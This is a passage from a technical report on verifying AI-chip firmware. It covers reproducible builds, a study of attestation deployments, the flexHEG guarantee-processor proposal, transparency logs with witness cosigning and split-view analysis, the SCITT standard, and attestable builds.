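The test shows only that a binary matches its source, which could still contain a backdoor in plain view. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which one version's source contains malicious code and the next version's doesn't. If the bad version compiles its successor, the successor can be infected even though its source is clean. He therefore recommends repeating the test for every release. Other build tools need checking too. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) describes a Thompson-style attack through a tool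 that processes binaries after compilation. Wheeler's method can cover such tools if the tester treats them as part of A, but it needs their source. If a chipmaker built its firmware with a private compiler, it would have to publish the compiler's source as well.

### A test of 115 deployments

Wilde and colleagues examined how often outsiders can rebuild software that relies on attestation. They collected 115 active deployments from a public list of open-source projects and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Of these, 95 use Intel SGX, which isolates a single program in an area called an enclave. Another 18 protect a whole virtual machine, 15 with AMD's SEV-SNP and three with Intel's TDX. The remaining two don't specify a technology.

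For each deployment, the researchers looked for source code with build instructions and for a reference measurement, either published or calculated from a released binary. If they found both, they built the latest release and compared its measurement with the reference. When that failed, they asked the developers for help.

| What Wilde and colleagues found | Deployments |
|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 22 |
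| Source only | 59 |
| Reference only | 7 |
| Both, and reproduced from public instructions | 7 |
| Both, and reproduced with the developers' help | 3 |
| Both, but not reproduced | 17 |
| Total | 115 |

The check could not be attempted for 88 of the 115 deployments, mostly because the developers had published the source but nothing to compare a build with. The other 27 offered both, and the researchers reproduced ten of them. None of the 31 academic projects, many of them prototypes, was reproducible. Among the other 84 deployments, the success rate was still only 12%.

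The choice of build tool seems to matter considerably. Seven of the 84 non-academic projects used Nix, Bazel or Yocto, which require developers to specify build inputs precisely, and three of those seven (42.9%) were reproducible. The rate was 22.2% for projects using ready-made Docker images, which package a program with its environment, 18.2% for those that built such images from a recipe, and 5.3% for the 57 projects with no specified build system. If build systems made no difference, differences at least this large among the four groups would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time (p = 0.012).

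These percentages come from few projects; 42.9% is three out of seven. Developers who care about reproducibility are also more likely to choose Nix, so the tool may not explain the whole difference. It could plausibly still help, because one developer told the researchers that Nix requires a hash for every input, whereas an ordinary install command in a Docker recipe fetches whatever version is current.

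These cases suggest that missing information is often the main obstacle. The SGX version of Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), a system for running shared applications among parties who don't trust each other, compiled without trouble but gave the wrong measurement. The build matched once Microsoft's developers told the researchers which folder path their automated build system used. Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs inside enclaves, was harder to reproduce. Its documentation named Ubuntu 22.04 as a supported system, but the official release was built on a Debian 11 machine. The researchers needed that machine's exact dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables to get a match.

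The researchers could not reproduce the SGX version of Secret Network, a blockchain that promises to keep its users' contracts private, even with help. Its developers sign the production build with an undisclosed key and confirmed that outsiders cannot reproduce that build. Users can read the source but have to trust the developers that the enclave runs it. The newer version for SEV-SNP comes with instructions, and the researchers reproduced its measurement. For TDX, the initial measurement and one of four further registers matched, but the other three did not, and nobody has explained why.

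The researchers often couldn't find the cause without the developers' help, and they never learned it for 11 of the 17 failures. With Mystikos, another system for running Linux programs in enclaves, they recovered the original folder path from the released binary and rebuilt with it, but the result still didn't match. Changing the file system also changed the output, so at least two factors affected it. If a state's inspectors found a mismatch like this in a rival's firmware, they couldn't tell whether an attack or an undocumented folder name had caused it.

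#### What the developers said

Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects. Five called reproducibility essential for security, but only one treated it as a priority, holding back releases that weren't reproducible. Eight gave it little or no priority. Seven took reproducibility to mean that others could repeat published results, as in academic research, and only three described building the same binary from the same source.

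The most common complaint, from six of the 12 participants, was that developers don't control everything that goes into a build. The work seems manageable. One participant had assigned an employee to it for five to six weeks, and the one who made it a priority estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development effort over the years. That participant advertised reproducibility to customers, who thought it important until they learned what checking involved and then settled for a "checkbox". We can't infer how common these attitudes are from 12 volunteers, half of them in academic jobs, but their answers are consistent with the low numbers in the technical test.

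Only four SEV-SNP deployments offered both source and a reference, but the researchers reproduced all four from public instructions, compared with three of 22 for SGX. The SEV-SNP results point against one interviewee's prediction that reproducibility would become "virtually impossible to guarantee" for SEV-SNP and TDX because protecting a whole virtual machine involves so much more code.

The study covers enclaves and virtual machines, so any conclusion about GPU firmware, including NVIDIA's, is an inference. A chipmaker may find reproducible builds easier in one way, because it controls its own build machines, and the successful cases give no reason to think that firmware is inherently harder. But if a chipmaker keeps its source closed, outsiders can't even try to rebuild the firmware, just as they can't for the 29 deployments that published no source.

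### Whether builds stay reproducible

A chip may run for years, so an inspector could need to rebuild its firmware long after release. Nanni and colleagues tried this with 18,904 app versions, published between September 2018 and February 2026, that F-Droid had already confirmed as reproducible. They managed to rebuild 83%, and 94% of those were still identical to the originals. Missing dependencies, the outside code and tools that a build downloads, caused 76% of the failures.

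Old builds therefore fail mainly because the tools and libraries they need are no longer available. A chipmaker or a treaty body could prevent many of these failures by archiving the exact versions with each release. Nix also seems to help. Nanni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 99% of Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 could still be rebuilt.

*Transparency has value*, a blog post on confidential computing in the cloud, argues for a more pessimistic view of new releases, because differences return whenever developers update their tools and many of the libraries they depend on aren't reproducible. It presents attestable builds as the better option. In these, protected hardware runs the build and signs a statement of its inputs and outputs. The F-Droid record gives some reason to be more hopeful, since the share of apps that were reproducible at publication has risen steadily.

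### How much firmware is open today

Outsiders can already rebuild some of the firmware in a confidential cloud session from public source and get the attested measurement. *Transparency has value* gives as examples Amazon's virtual firmware, which starts its customers' virtual machines, and stage0, a small alternative from Project Oak. Publishing the source doesn't always make this possible. Microsoft publishes the source of OpenHCL, which performs a similar job on Azure, but its production builds aren't reproducible, according to *Reproducibility*, a page from a guide to confidential computing. The same page describes most cloud providers' firmware as a black box.

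All of this code runs on the main processor. The firmware on AI chips is much less open, although the public evidence is thin and dates from 2025. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes AI accelerator designs as generally proprietary, which fits what Gu and colleagues found in the H100. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent is open source, but it runs on the server, not on the AI chip.

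A chipmaker could open its firmware in stages. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which power the GPU System Processor. According to Petrie and Aarne, this processor has full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) urge companies to open modules of this kind and give the GPU System Processor as an example. Its firmware would be among the most useful for a customer worried about a backdoor to read.

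### Open roots of trust and guarantee processors

The root of trust is a natural place to start because every other check depends on it and it can be fairly small. Caliptra and OpenTitan are two open designs. But if the firmware being measured is closed, an open root of trust will accurately report the hash of a program that nobody outside the company can read.

Nobody can hash a finished chip, as they can a firmware file, to confirm that the factory followed the published design. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests physically scanning randomly selected chips and comparing the scans with the design. It also suggests buying processors from different manufacturers, running the same instructions on all of them and checking that the outputs agree.

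These ideas are part of a larger proposal called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would sit inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the AI chip's activity and sign claims about it, such as that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computation. Rival states would need to trust these claims, so Petrie and colleagues require the system to be "fully open source and auditable".

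The proposal applies the same principle to updates. In the 2024 version, the chip's owner could compile each firmware update from the open source code. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if a set number of parties, which could include several governments, had signed it. If the build is reproducible, each government can rebuild the update before signing and know which program it is approving. Otherwise, the signatures would show only that several parties had accepted the same binary without being able to check it against the source by rebuilding it.

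Under this plan, the AI chip's own firmware could stay closed. In the most ambitious version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer it can read. Petrie and Aarne argue that this allows robust checks without trusting how the AI chip works inside. The closed firmware would then matter less, but this version would need a lot of new hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimated that designing a suitable open processor would take 10 to 40 person-years, and they wanted the system ready for large data centres by 2027. They note that changing the firmware on existing chips would be faster, but auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated guarantee processor.

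### Trade secrets and attackers who read the code

Chipmakers have an obvious reason to refuse, since competitors would read the code too. Petrie and Aarne reply that a dedicated guarantee processor can be open without exposing trade secrets, because it is smaller and simpler than an AI chip and its performance matters less. This seems right for a new processor that only checks and signs, but it is less convincing for the GPU System Processor, whose firmware may well contain details NVIDIA would rather keep from competitors.

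Wheeler suggests instead that widely trusted organisations could receive a company's private source code, rebuild the firmware from it and publish the hashes. Anyone who distrusted one organisation could ask another to repeat the work, and the source would stay private. This would catch a binary that doesn't match the source the company handed over. However, only organisations given the source could check, and rival states would have to agree on which ones those are.

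The other common objection is that published code helps attackers find flaws. A participant in Wilde and colleagues' interviews raised the hardest case, an urgent security fix. Rebuilders need the new source as soon as the fix comes out, but attackers can use it to find the flaw in the old version, which many customers will still be running.

*Transparency has value* argues for openness because auditors can find and report flaws in published code, and customers can see for themselves whether a flaw affects them. Keeping the source closed doesn't stop a determined attacker, since anyone with the binary can analyse it, though the post concedes that this is slow and error-prone. The post also recommends that cloud providers announce new firmware, with its source and measurement, well before they install it, so that auditors have time to object. But when a fix is urgent, that delay would make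 the participant's problem worse.

As a compromise, a vendor could release the fixed binary and its hash immediately and the source a few weeks later, once most customers had updated. Rebuilders would then check that the source produces the same binary. Until then, customers would have to trust the vendor, and a vendor under pressure could describe a secretly altered release as an urgent fix. The deception might last only weeks, because the vendor would have to publish matching source when the delay ended, but that could be long enough to copy one customer's data.

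## Recording every approved version in a public log

A vendor that withholds its source code, or delays releasing it, can still announce each new firmware version as soon as it approves it. Supporters of transparency logs want verifiers to require this by rejecting any reference value, even one with a valid signature, that comes without proof that it is in a public log. They see secrecy as the main danger, because altered firmware is easiest to slip through when only the target sees the approval.

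A transparency log is a public list whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove any without detection. NVIDIA already publishes a list of its manifests, but a customer can't tell from it whether NVIDIA has edited the list or sent somebody else a different one, both of which a transparency log is designed to reveal.

The toy chip's genuine firmware gives a value of 67, and its altered firmware gives 70. Under the proposed rule, the target's verifier would reject a chip reporting 70 unless that value was in the public log. To get the altered firmware accepted, a dishonest provider would have to log 70 where everyone could see it.

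### Certificate Transparency

The idea comes from the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Organisations called certificate authorities issue them, and a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority it trusts. In the summer of 2011 somebody broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them covered Google's sites, and an attacker used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran.

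The false certificates had valid signatures, so most browsers accepted them. In July, DigiNotar discovered the break-in but didn't tell the public. The public learned of the false Google certificate only in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys for Google's sites. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

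Engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Its aim, according to Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's 2021 specification, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, is for browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which would force authorities to log every certificate they issue. Chrome and Safari began to require logging in 2018.

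An authority sends a log a preliminary version of each certificate before issuing the real one. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log. The authority attaches this timestamp to the finished certificate for browsers to check. According to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, Let's Encrypt submits every certificate it issues. Website owners can then watch the logs for certificates they never requested. With such a system in 2011, Google could have found the false certificate without waiting for a user to see a warning.

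A signed timestamp is only a promise to add an entry to the log. Valsorda explains in *Building a Transparent Keyserver* that newer logs give the recipient a mathematical proof that the entry is already there, which the recipient can check offline. A firmware log would work the same way.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

The operator arranges the log as a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. Laurie and colleagues define the two kinds of hash as follows:

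leaf = H(0x00 || entry)

node = H(0x01 || left || right)

The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, a dishonest operator could pass off two joined hashes from inside the tree as a logged entry.

Suppose a log has eight approved values for toy chips of various models, and 67 is the sixth. The toy hash is still the remainder after division by 97, and the toy prefixes are the digits 0 and 1. A leading 0 doesn't change a number, so each leaf hash equals its entry.

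| Level of the tree | Hashes from left to right |
|---|---|
| Eight leaves | 11, 45, 23, 88, 35, 67, 54, 18 |
| Four pairs | 87, 69, 84, 92 |
| Two halves | 48, 62 |
| Root | 21 |

The parent of leaves 11 and 45 is 87, because the remainder for 11145 is 87. Likewise, 48 is the parent of 87 and 69, and it covers the left half of the log. The root is the parent of 48 and 62.

To prove that 67 is the sixth entry, the operator sends the verifier 35, 92 and 48, the three neighbouring hashes needed to compute the root.

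1. Join 67 to its left neighbour, 35. H(13567) = 84.
2. Join 84 to its right neighbour, 92. H(18492) = 62.
3. Join 62 to its left neighbour, 48. H(14862) = 21.

The result matches the root, so 67 is in the log. If the operator sends the same three hashes as proof for 70, the verifier gets 87, then 71, then 30, and rejects the proof. With a real hash function, nobody can find other neighbouring hashes that would lead from 70 to the right root.

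Each extra hash in the proof doubles the number of log entries the proof can cover. Three hashes are enough for 2³ = 8 entries, and twenty are enough for 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. With 32-byte hashes, a proof for a log of about a million entries takes 640 bytes.

A similar proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the verifier last saw the log when it had four entries, and recorded the root as 48. The log now has eight entries and the root is 21. The operator sends one more hash, 62, and the verifier calculates H(14862) = 21. This shows that 48 is the hash of the new tree's left half, so the first four entries haven't changed. Replacing any of them would have changed that hash. The proof needs more hashes when the old size isn't a power of two. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, growth from three entries to seven takes four hashes.

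### Two lists from one log

Both kinds of proof depend on having the right root. The operator therefore publishes checkpoints, signed statements of the log's current size and root. *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for log software, includes a sample checkpoint for a log with 20,852,163 entries. A proof that a given entry is in that log would need at most 25 hashes.

Other parties, called monitors, download every new entry, recalculate the root and look for entries that shouldn't be there. Anyone can run one.

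A dishonest operator can evade the monitors by keeping two lists. In the toy log, the target sees a list with 70 in sixth place and a checkpoint with the root 30, while everyone else sees 67 in that place and a checkpoint with the root 21. The target's verifier gets a valid proof that 70 is in the log and can confirm that the list grew properly from the first four entries, since H(14871) = 30. This is called a split view, and neither side can detect it alone. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate log could do the same, so its users have to treat the operator as a trusted third party.

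If the target and a monitor compared checkpoints, they would have two different signed roots for a log of size eight. The *tlog checkpoint* specification forbids an operator from signing two checkpoints that no consistency proof can connect, so the pair would prove misconduct. But the target and monitor need a way to compare them. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) reviewed schemes for passing checkpoints around and found almost none in use. The existing proposals needed major changes to internet infrastructure, communication among many parties, or a blockchain. An attacker may also control all of the target's connections. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) proposes a scheme for that case, in which independent parties countersign a statement before anyone relies on it.

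These parties are called witnesses. A witness for a log does the following:

1. It receives a new checkpoint from the operator, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that it signed.
2. It checks the operator's signature and compares the old size with its own record.
3. It checks the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the root has to be the same as before.
4. It saves the new checkpoint, then returns a countersignature with the time.

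A witness that has signed the root 21 for size eight will refuse to sign a different root, 30, for the same size. It doesn't have to read the entries and needs to store only the latest checkpoint for each log, so it takes few resources to run.

A single countersignature shows only that nobody has presented that witness with a conflicting list, according to Sigsum (2022), a project that develops transparency logs. The log's operator could still show a different list to another witness. A verifier therefore needs countersignatures from several witnesses, and has to decide how many.

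### How many witnesses an attacker needs

Suppose there are n witnesses and every verifier and monitor demands signatures from at least k of them. Let A be the set of witnesses who signed the public list and B the set who signed the target's list. Each set has at least k members, but there are only n witnesses altogether, so some of them must be in both:

|A ∩ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∪ B| ≥ k + k − n = 2k − n

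If each list needs signatures from k of n witnesses, any two conflicting lists must share at least 2k − n signers. An honest witness never signs both, so the log operator needs at least that many dishonest witnesses to show different lists to different people. The log can keep running with up to n − k witnesses offline.

| Witnesses (n) | Signatures required (k) | Dishonest witnesses needed (2k − n) | Witnesses that may be offline (n − k) |
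|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 13 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

With five witnesses and four required signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses to get two conflicting lists signed. Requiring all five signatures would be safer, but then any one witness could halt every new approval by going offline. Adding witnesses eases this trade-off. Requiring eight signatures from thirteen witnesses still means the operator needs three dishonest ones, but five can be offline. If only half the witnesses or fewer must sign, the operator doesn't need any dishonest witnesses, because it can show each list to a different half.

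Meiklejohn and colleagues prove an equivalent result starting from F, the number of dishonest witnesses a designer wants the system to withstand. The verifier needs at least (n + F + 1)/2 signatures, which is four when n = 5 and F = 2.

Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign anything. If the verifier requires signatures from four out of five witnesses, two dishonest ones can't create a split view, but they can block every release, including an urgent security fix. In a message to Sigsum's mailing list, Möller works out that to prevent both attacks, the verifier has to require signatures from more than two-thirds of the witnesses, and that tolerating even one dishonest witness takes at least four witnesses in total. A four-out-of-five rule therefore protects against both attacks only when no more than one witness is dishonest.

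The verifier and the monitors can require different numbers of signatures. If the verifier requires signatures from k of n witnesses and the monitors require j, the two sets share at least k + j − n witnesses. Valsorda gives an example in which verifiers accept three signatures out of ten, so monitors need at least eight. The two sets could then share only one witness, so one dishonest witness could be enough for an attack. If the monitors required all ten signatures, the operator would need three dishonest witnesses.

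A verifier can also require the signature of one particular witness, as Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest for browser makers. This could be very useful under a treaty, because a country could run its own witness and have both its verifier and its monitors require that witness's signature. The verifier and monitors would then have to be using the same list, and the country wouldn't have to trust any foreign witness or the log's operator. The country would still need monitors that can recognise a suspicious entry.

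The extra signatures add negligible delay to a firmware release. Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the process with 100 milliseconds of delay between any two parties. Collecting enough signatures for a new checkpoint took 0.3 seconds with many witnesses and 3.1 seconds in their hardest setting, which had few witnesses, a quarter of them dishonest and each online only 90% of the time.

#### Hiding an entry behind an old checkpoint

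An operator can also hide an entry without creating a second list. It adds 70 to the only list, gets witnesses to countersign the new checkpoint and gives that checkpoint to the target, but keeps sending monitors one from before the addition. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) notes that nobody could later prove that the log or the witnesses did anything wrong.

Timestamps solve most of this problem, because a monitor can reject a checkpoint whose countersignatures are too old. The check is easy to forget. Valsorda left it out of the first version of his demonstration service and later added it in about 15 lines of code. How monitors get their checkpoints also matters, but the witness specification has only a placeholder for that mechanism and a note that it is still under discussion.

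### What a firmware entry should contain

Valsorda calls the design of the entry the most important part of setting up a log. Monitors need enough information to pick out the entries that concern them, but nobody can delete an entry later, so it shouldn't contain anything private or harmful. For an AI chip, a reasonable entry would have these fields:

| Field | Why it belongs in the entry |
|---|---|
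| Hash of the manifest, and the measurements in it | The verifier can match the entry to the chip's report |
| Version | Monitors can spot two different hashes for one version |
| Device model and board variant | Customers can find the entries for the chips they own |
| Hash of the source, or a signed build statement | Rebuilders or inspectors know which source to check against |
| Signer | The vendor can see which of its keys approved the firmware |
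| Link to the binary | Researchers can analyse what the vendor approved |

The measurements should cover settings, such as debug access, as well as code. Each log entry should also name the device model, since NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 manifest left the product's name out of its statements.

Google's *Firmware Transparency demo design* treats each entry as a set of claims by the vendor, including that the hash is the only one for a given device, class and version. If the vendor later approves different firmware under the same version number, the two entries publicly contradict each other. For NVIDIA's GPUs, the rule would have to be a little looser, because a memory repair changes a chip's measurements without changing the version. The entry could list all the acceptable values, so that any later addition would stand out.

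A vendor with closed firmware could log the hash of its source without revealing the source. If an inspector later gained access, the vendor would have to produce the exact files it had committed to and couldn't substitute a clean copy. This works only if somebody keeps those files. Valsorda's service logs only hashes of its users' keys, so it saves each original key before logging the hash. If it lost one, nobody could distinguish the loss from a refusal to hand over a malicious key. Likewise, if a chipmaker lost an old binary, nobody could tell whether it was hiding a malicious one.

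### Submitting an entry and passing on the receipt

The vendor would normally submit the entry just before release, get back a receipt proving that the entry is in the log, and distribute the receipt with the manifest. In a log with witnesses, the receipt should contain the inclusion proof, the checkpoint and the witnesses' countersignatures. A verifier that already has the public keys of the log and its witnesses can check the receipt offline, which would help an inspector in a data centre without an outside connection.

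In NVIDIA's sequence of checks, the receipt check would come right after the signature check on each manifest. It wouldn't require any change to the chip, but NVIDIA's result format would need a new field for it. Customers would need to run the check on their own machines, because NVIDIA's cloud verifier could report a valid receipt when none exists.

Google's *Firmware Transparency*, a demonstration built around a simulated device, shows how the check changes an attack. The device won't start unless the firmware comes with a valid manifest and proof of logging. The attacker goes through four attempts:

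1. The attacker overwrites the firmware. Its hash no longer matches the manifest, so the device refuses to start.
2. The attacker puts the new hash in the manifest. This breaks the vendor's signature, and the device refuses again.
3. The attacker signs the new manifest with the vendor's stolen key. The signature is now valid, but the device refuses because the manifest isn't in the log.
4. The attacker adds the manifest to the log. The device accepts it, but a monitor sees the entry and alerts the vendor.

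The third attempt would succeed against an ordinary signature check. In the fourth, the monitor detects the malware by a particular word that real malware wouldn't contain, but the vendor would still see a log entry that it hadn't made. Google has also applied the idea to real devices. Pixel owners can use the log in *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023) to check that Google has published their firmware version.

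Submissions don't have to come from the vendor. Anyone can add a certificate to a certificate log if it chains to an authority the log accepts. A firmware log with the same rule would let customers submit a manifest they had received but couldn't find in the log. The vendor's signature on the manifest would show that it came from the vendor.

Logging would also help with unannounced firmware changes by cloud providers, a problem raised in *Transparency has value*. After the discovery in 2023 of BlackLotus, malware that attacks a machine's start-up process, providers had to force virtual machines to restart with repaired firmware. This was faster than leaving it to customers, according to the post, but it means that a provider can restart a confidential virtual machine at any time with different signed firmware that nobody has announced, and the attestation service may already accept it. Customers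 who run their own verifiers find out when they encounter an unknown measurement. If the provider had to log the firmware before using it, these customers could get the new value from the log and set a minimum waiting period before accepting it.

### SCITT, a standard for logging signed statements

A chipmaker wouldn't have to invent the formats for a public log of approved firmware. In June 2026 the IETF published RFC 9943, the architecture for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). The RFC, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), extends Certificate Transparency to any signed statement about a product, and firmware is one of its examples.

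In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service authenticates whoever submitted the statement, verifies the issuer's signature and applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. The service must also log the policy so an auditor can later check whether the service followed it. The sample receipt in the standard is for a log of eight entries, and its proof has three hashes, like the one for the toy chip.

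The receipt goes in a part of the file that the issuer's signature doesn't cover, so adding it doesn't invalidate the signature. An issuer can register the same statement with several services and attach all the receipts. A treaty could therefore require a receipt from a service in each country.

SCITT would fit NVIDIA's GPU manifests fairly well because its list of suitable contents includes the format they use, software identification tags. SCITT also accepts encrypted statements and statements that contain only a hash, so a chipmaker could log closed firmware without giving it to the service. Competitors could still learn something about the chipmaker's releases from the order and timing of entries.

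The standard requires a service to show everyone the same list but doesn't specify how. It mentions trusted hardware and consensus among several parties as possible methods. A verifier that relies on SCITT should find out which method the service uses, because a receipt alone doesn't rule out the service showing different lists to different people.

Under the standard, a service whose receipt key is stolen can restore its list to a point before the theft and continue with new keys. This is a sensible way to recover, but it removes entries that somebody may have relied on. An honest witness would refuse to countersign the shortened list as a continuation of the old one, so the service would have to start again openly as a new log. Monitors should keep copies of the entries it dropped.

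### Witness networks today

Several groups already run witnesses that a firmware log could use. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes two networks developed by TrustFabric, a team at Google. The first, OmniWitness, was software that volunteers ran to check several logs, including one for the Linux Vendor Firmware Service, which distributes firmware updates. It was hard to keep everybody's software and list of logs up to date. TrustFabric then built ArmoredWitness, a small device with open hardware and reproducible firmware, and placed 15 with trusted custodians.

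Fifteen devices may count as fewer than fifteen independent witnesses in the collusion bound, because TrustFabric is the organisation behind all of them and a flaw or secret change in their shared firmware could affect every device at once. The open design and a log of the devices' own firmware make such a change easier to detect, but transparency.dev wants more organisations to run witnesses.

The Witness Network lists public witnesses from different operators, which automatically start checking any log that joins its list. According to transparency.dev, its members were still moving from testing to regular service in 2026, and TrustFabric was preparing its production witness.

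Choosing the witnesses also takes care. Glasklar Teknik's *Named policies for Sigsum* explains that each verifier needs a policy listing the keys of the logs and witnesses it trusts and the number of signatures it requires. Valsorda's demonstration service requires two signatures out of three, from TrustFabric, the privacy company Mullvad and his own organisation, Geomys. By the bound above, an attacker needs just one dishonest witness. Geomys runs both the log and a witness, so it could sign two different lists, show one to TrustFabric and the other to Mullvad, and get two signatures on each. This may be acceptable for a demonstration, but a chipmaker's log should require enough signatures from outsiders to prevent it. The chipmaker could then safely run the log itself.

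### Limits of a log

A log doesn't prevent an attack. In Google's demonstration, the device accepts the malicious firmware as soon as the attacker logs it. By the time the vendor or a monitor notices the entry and someone withdraws the approval, the firmware may already have copied a customer's data. Valsorda describes the benefit as borrowed time, with the operator staking its reputation on an entry that others can check later. This is a stronger deterrent for a company that cares about its reputation than for an intelligence service that needs access only briefly.

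An entry also doesn't describe what the code does. A vendor can log backdoored firmware with the correct hash, version and signer. Google says that its log "doesn't guarantee that the firmware is 'good'". Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register false statements, so a build statement in the log is only as reliable as whoever signed it.

Firmware logs are also harder to check than certificate logs, because only the vendor knows which versions should exist. A website owner knows which certificates they requested, so they can recognise a false one, and they are usually independent of the authority that issued it. A firmware log therefore works best against a thief or a rogue employee, whom the vendor wants to catch. If the vendor is responsible, or a state has forced it to cooperate, outsiders must rely on indirect signs, such as an approved version that no customer received or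 a binary that doesn't match its source.

A vendor could make those signs harder to see. NVIDIA's start-up firmware comes in versions for different boards, so a version made for a single target could look like an update for a rare board. If the vendor instead sent the altered firmware to everyone as a routine release, its log entry would also look normal.

A receipt also doesn't show that a version is current. It proves that the version is in the log, and the log keeps old entries forever, including those for firmware with known flaws. A vendor can add a later entry that withdraws its approval, but a verifier that checks only the old receipt won't detect the withdrawal. Valsorda's service has the same weakness, and he and others are developing an index that would let a log prove which entry is the latest. They expected it to be ready for regular use by the end of 2026. Without such an index,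 a verifier has to read the log or get a recent list of withdrawn versions from someone who does.

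## Checking closed firmware without publishing it

A log of approved versions gives outsiders the hash of each one, but they can't easily tell what the firmware does without its source, which chipmakers are unlikely to publish for their GPUs. Some researchers and companies therefore want reference values to come with both the maker's signature and an assurance from a person or a protected machine that has examined the source in confidence.

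Secrecy may protect chipmakers less than they think. Baker and colleagues point to reports that thieves have already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips, which would leave chipmakers with less to lose from deliberate disclosure. Even so, customers can't force NVIDIA to publish its code.

An auditor who reads the source code can't be sure that the binary on the chip was built from it. Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable builds*, point out that audit reports generally identify a version of the source code, not the hash of the binary that the company ships. In 2020, attackers broke into the server that built updates for SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and added malicious code there without changing the source. Customers in industry and government installed the altered updates, and an audit of the source would not have found the malicious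 code.

### Attestable builds

An attestable build closes this gap by running the build on a protected machine, whose memory the machine's owner can't read or change. Hugenroth and colleagues' design works as follows:

1. A control program starts a fresh protected machine from a public image, so anyone can work out what its measurements should be.
2. Inside the machine, a small trusted program called the Enclave Client opens a sandbox, a sealed-off area for running code that may be hostile.
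3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, hashes them and passes the hash to the Enclave Client.
4. The Enclave Client stores this hash and refuses any later replacement. Only then does the build start.
5. When the build finishes, the sandbox passes on the hash of the finished binary.
6. The Enclave Client asks the hardware to sign an attestation covering the machine's image, the source hash and the binary hash.
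7. The build service publishes this certificate with the binary and in a transparency log, and the control program destroys the machine.

The build needs a sandbox because it runs whatever scripts come with the source, and the hardware's attestation covers only the machine's state at start-up. Without the sandbox, a hostile script could replace the stored source hash with the hash of a clean version. Even inside the sandbox, a script could swap in a different binary at the end of the build, but a reviewer could find that script because it is part of the hashed source.

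Suppose the genuine source of the toy chip's main firmware has the hash 26, and its certificate links source 26 to binary 58. The altered firmware comes from source with a different hash, say 83, and the vendor gets an equally valid certificate linking source 83 to binary 59. An outsider who can't read either source has no reason to prefer one certificate to the other. But the vendor can no longer show a reviewer source 26 and claim that binary 59 came from it.

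Attestable builds also work for firmware that is hard to reproduce because the vendor signs parts of it during the build, such as the start-up program in a smartphone's firmware. Signing usually involves a fresh random number, so the signature and everything built around it differ each time. This doesn't affect an attestable build, because nobody has to produce the same binary twice.

#### Cost and remaining trust

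Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and connected it to GitHub Actions, a widely used build service. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of a project's configuration. The researchers tested the prototype on nine small programs, including five Debian packages that were not yet reproducible, and on two large ones, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler.

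| Where the build ran | All eleven programs | Clang alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine, standard sandbox | 1 h 22 min | 54 min |
| Protected machine, standard sandbox | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 63 min (+18%) |
| Protected machine, hardened sandbox | 2 h 14 min (+62%) | 79 min (+48%) |

Starting the protected machine took another 42 seconds on average, which a build service could avoid by starting some machines in advance. These delays would hardly matter to a chipmaker releasing a new firmware version. If the vendor is the suspect, the hardened sandbox seems worth the extra time, because it intercepts every request the build makes to the operating system.

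Anyone relying on the certificate still has to trust the maker of the protected hardware. They also have to trust the public image, which contains the Enclave Client and the sandbox. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend making the first image with a reproducible build, so that others can check it.

They also tested the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found attacks only when the recipient skipped the checks. This is good evidence that the protocol's logic is sound, but they assumed that the hardware is trustworthy and that the log has enough witnesses.

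A chipmaker would also worry about keeping its source code secret. Hugenroth and colleagues list support for closed source as an advantage of their approach, but their threat model doesn't include keeping the source secret. They say only that the design could be adapted to do so.

### Kettle and secret source code

Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, describe an open-source build system with a procedure for secret code. The vendor sends nothing until the build machine has proved what software it runs:

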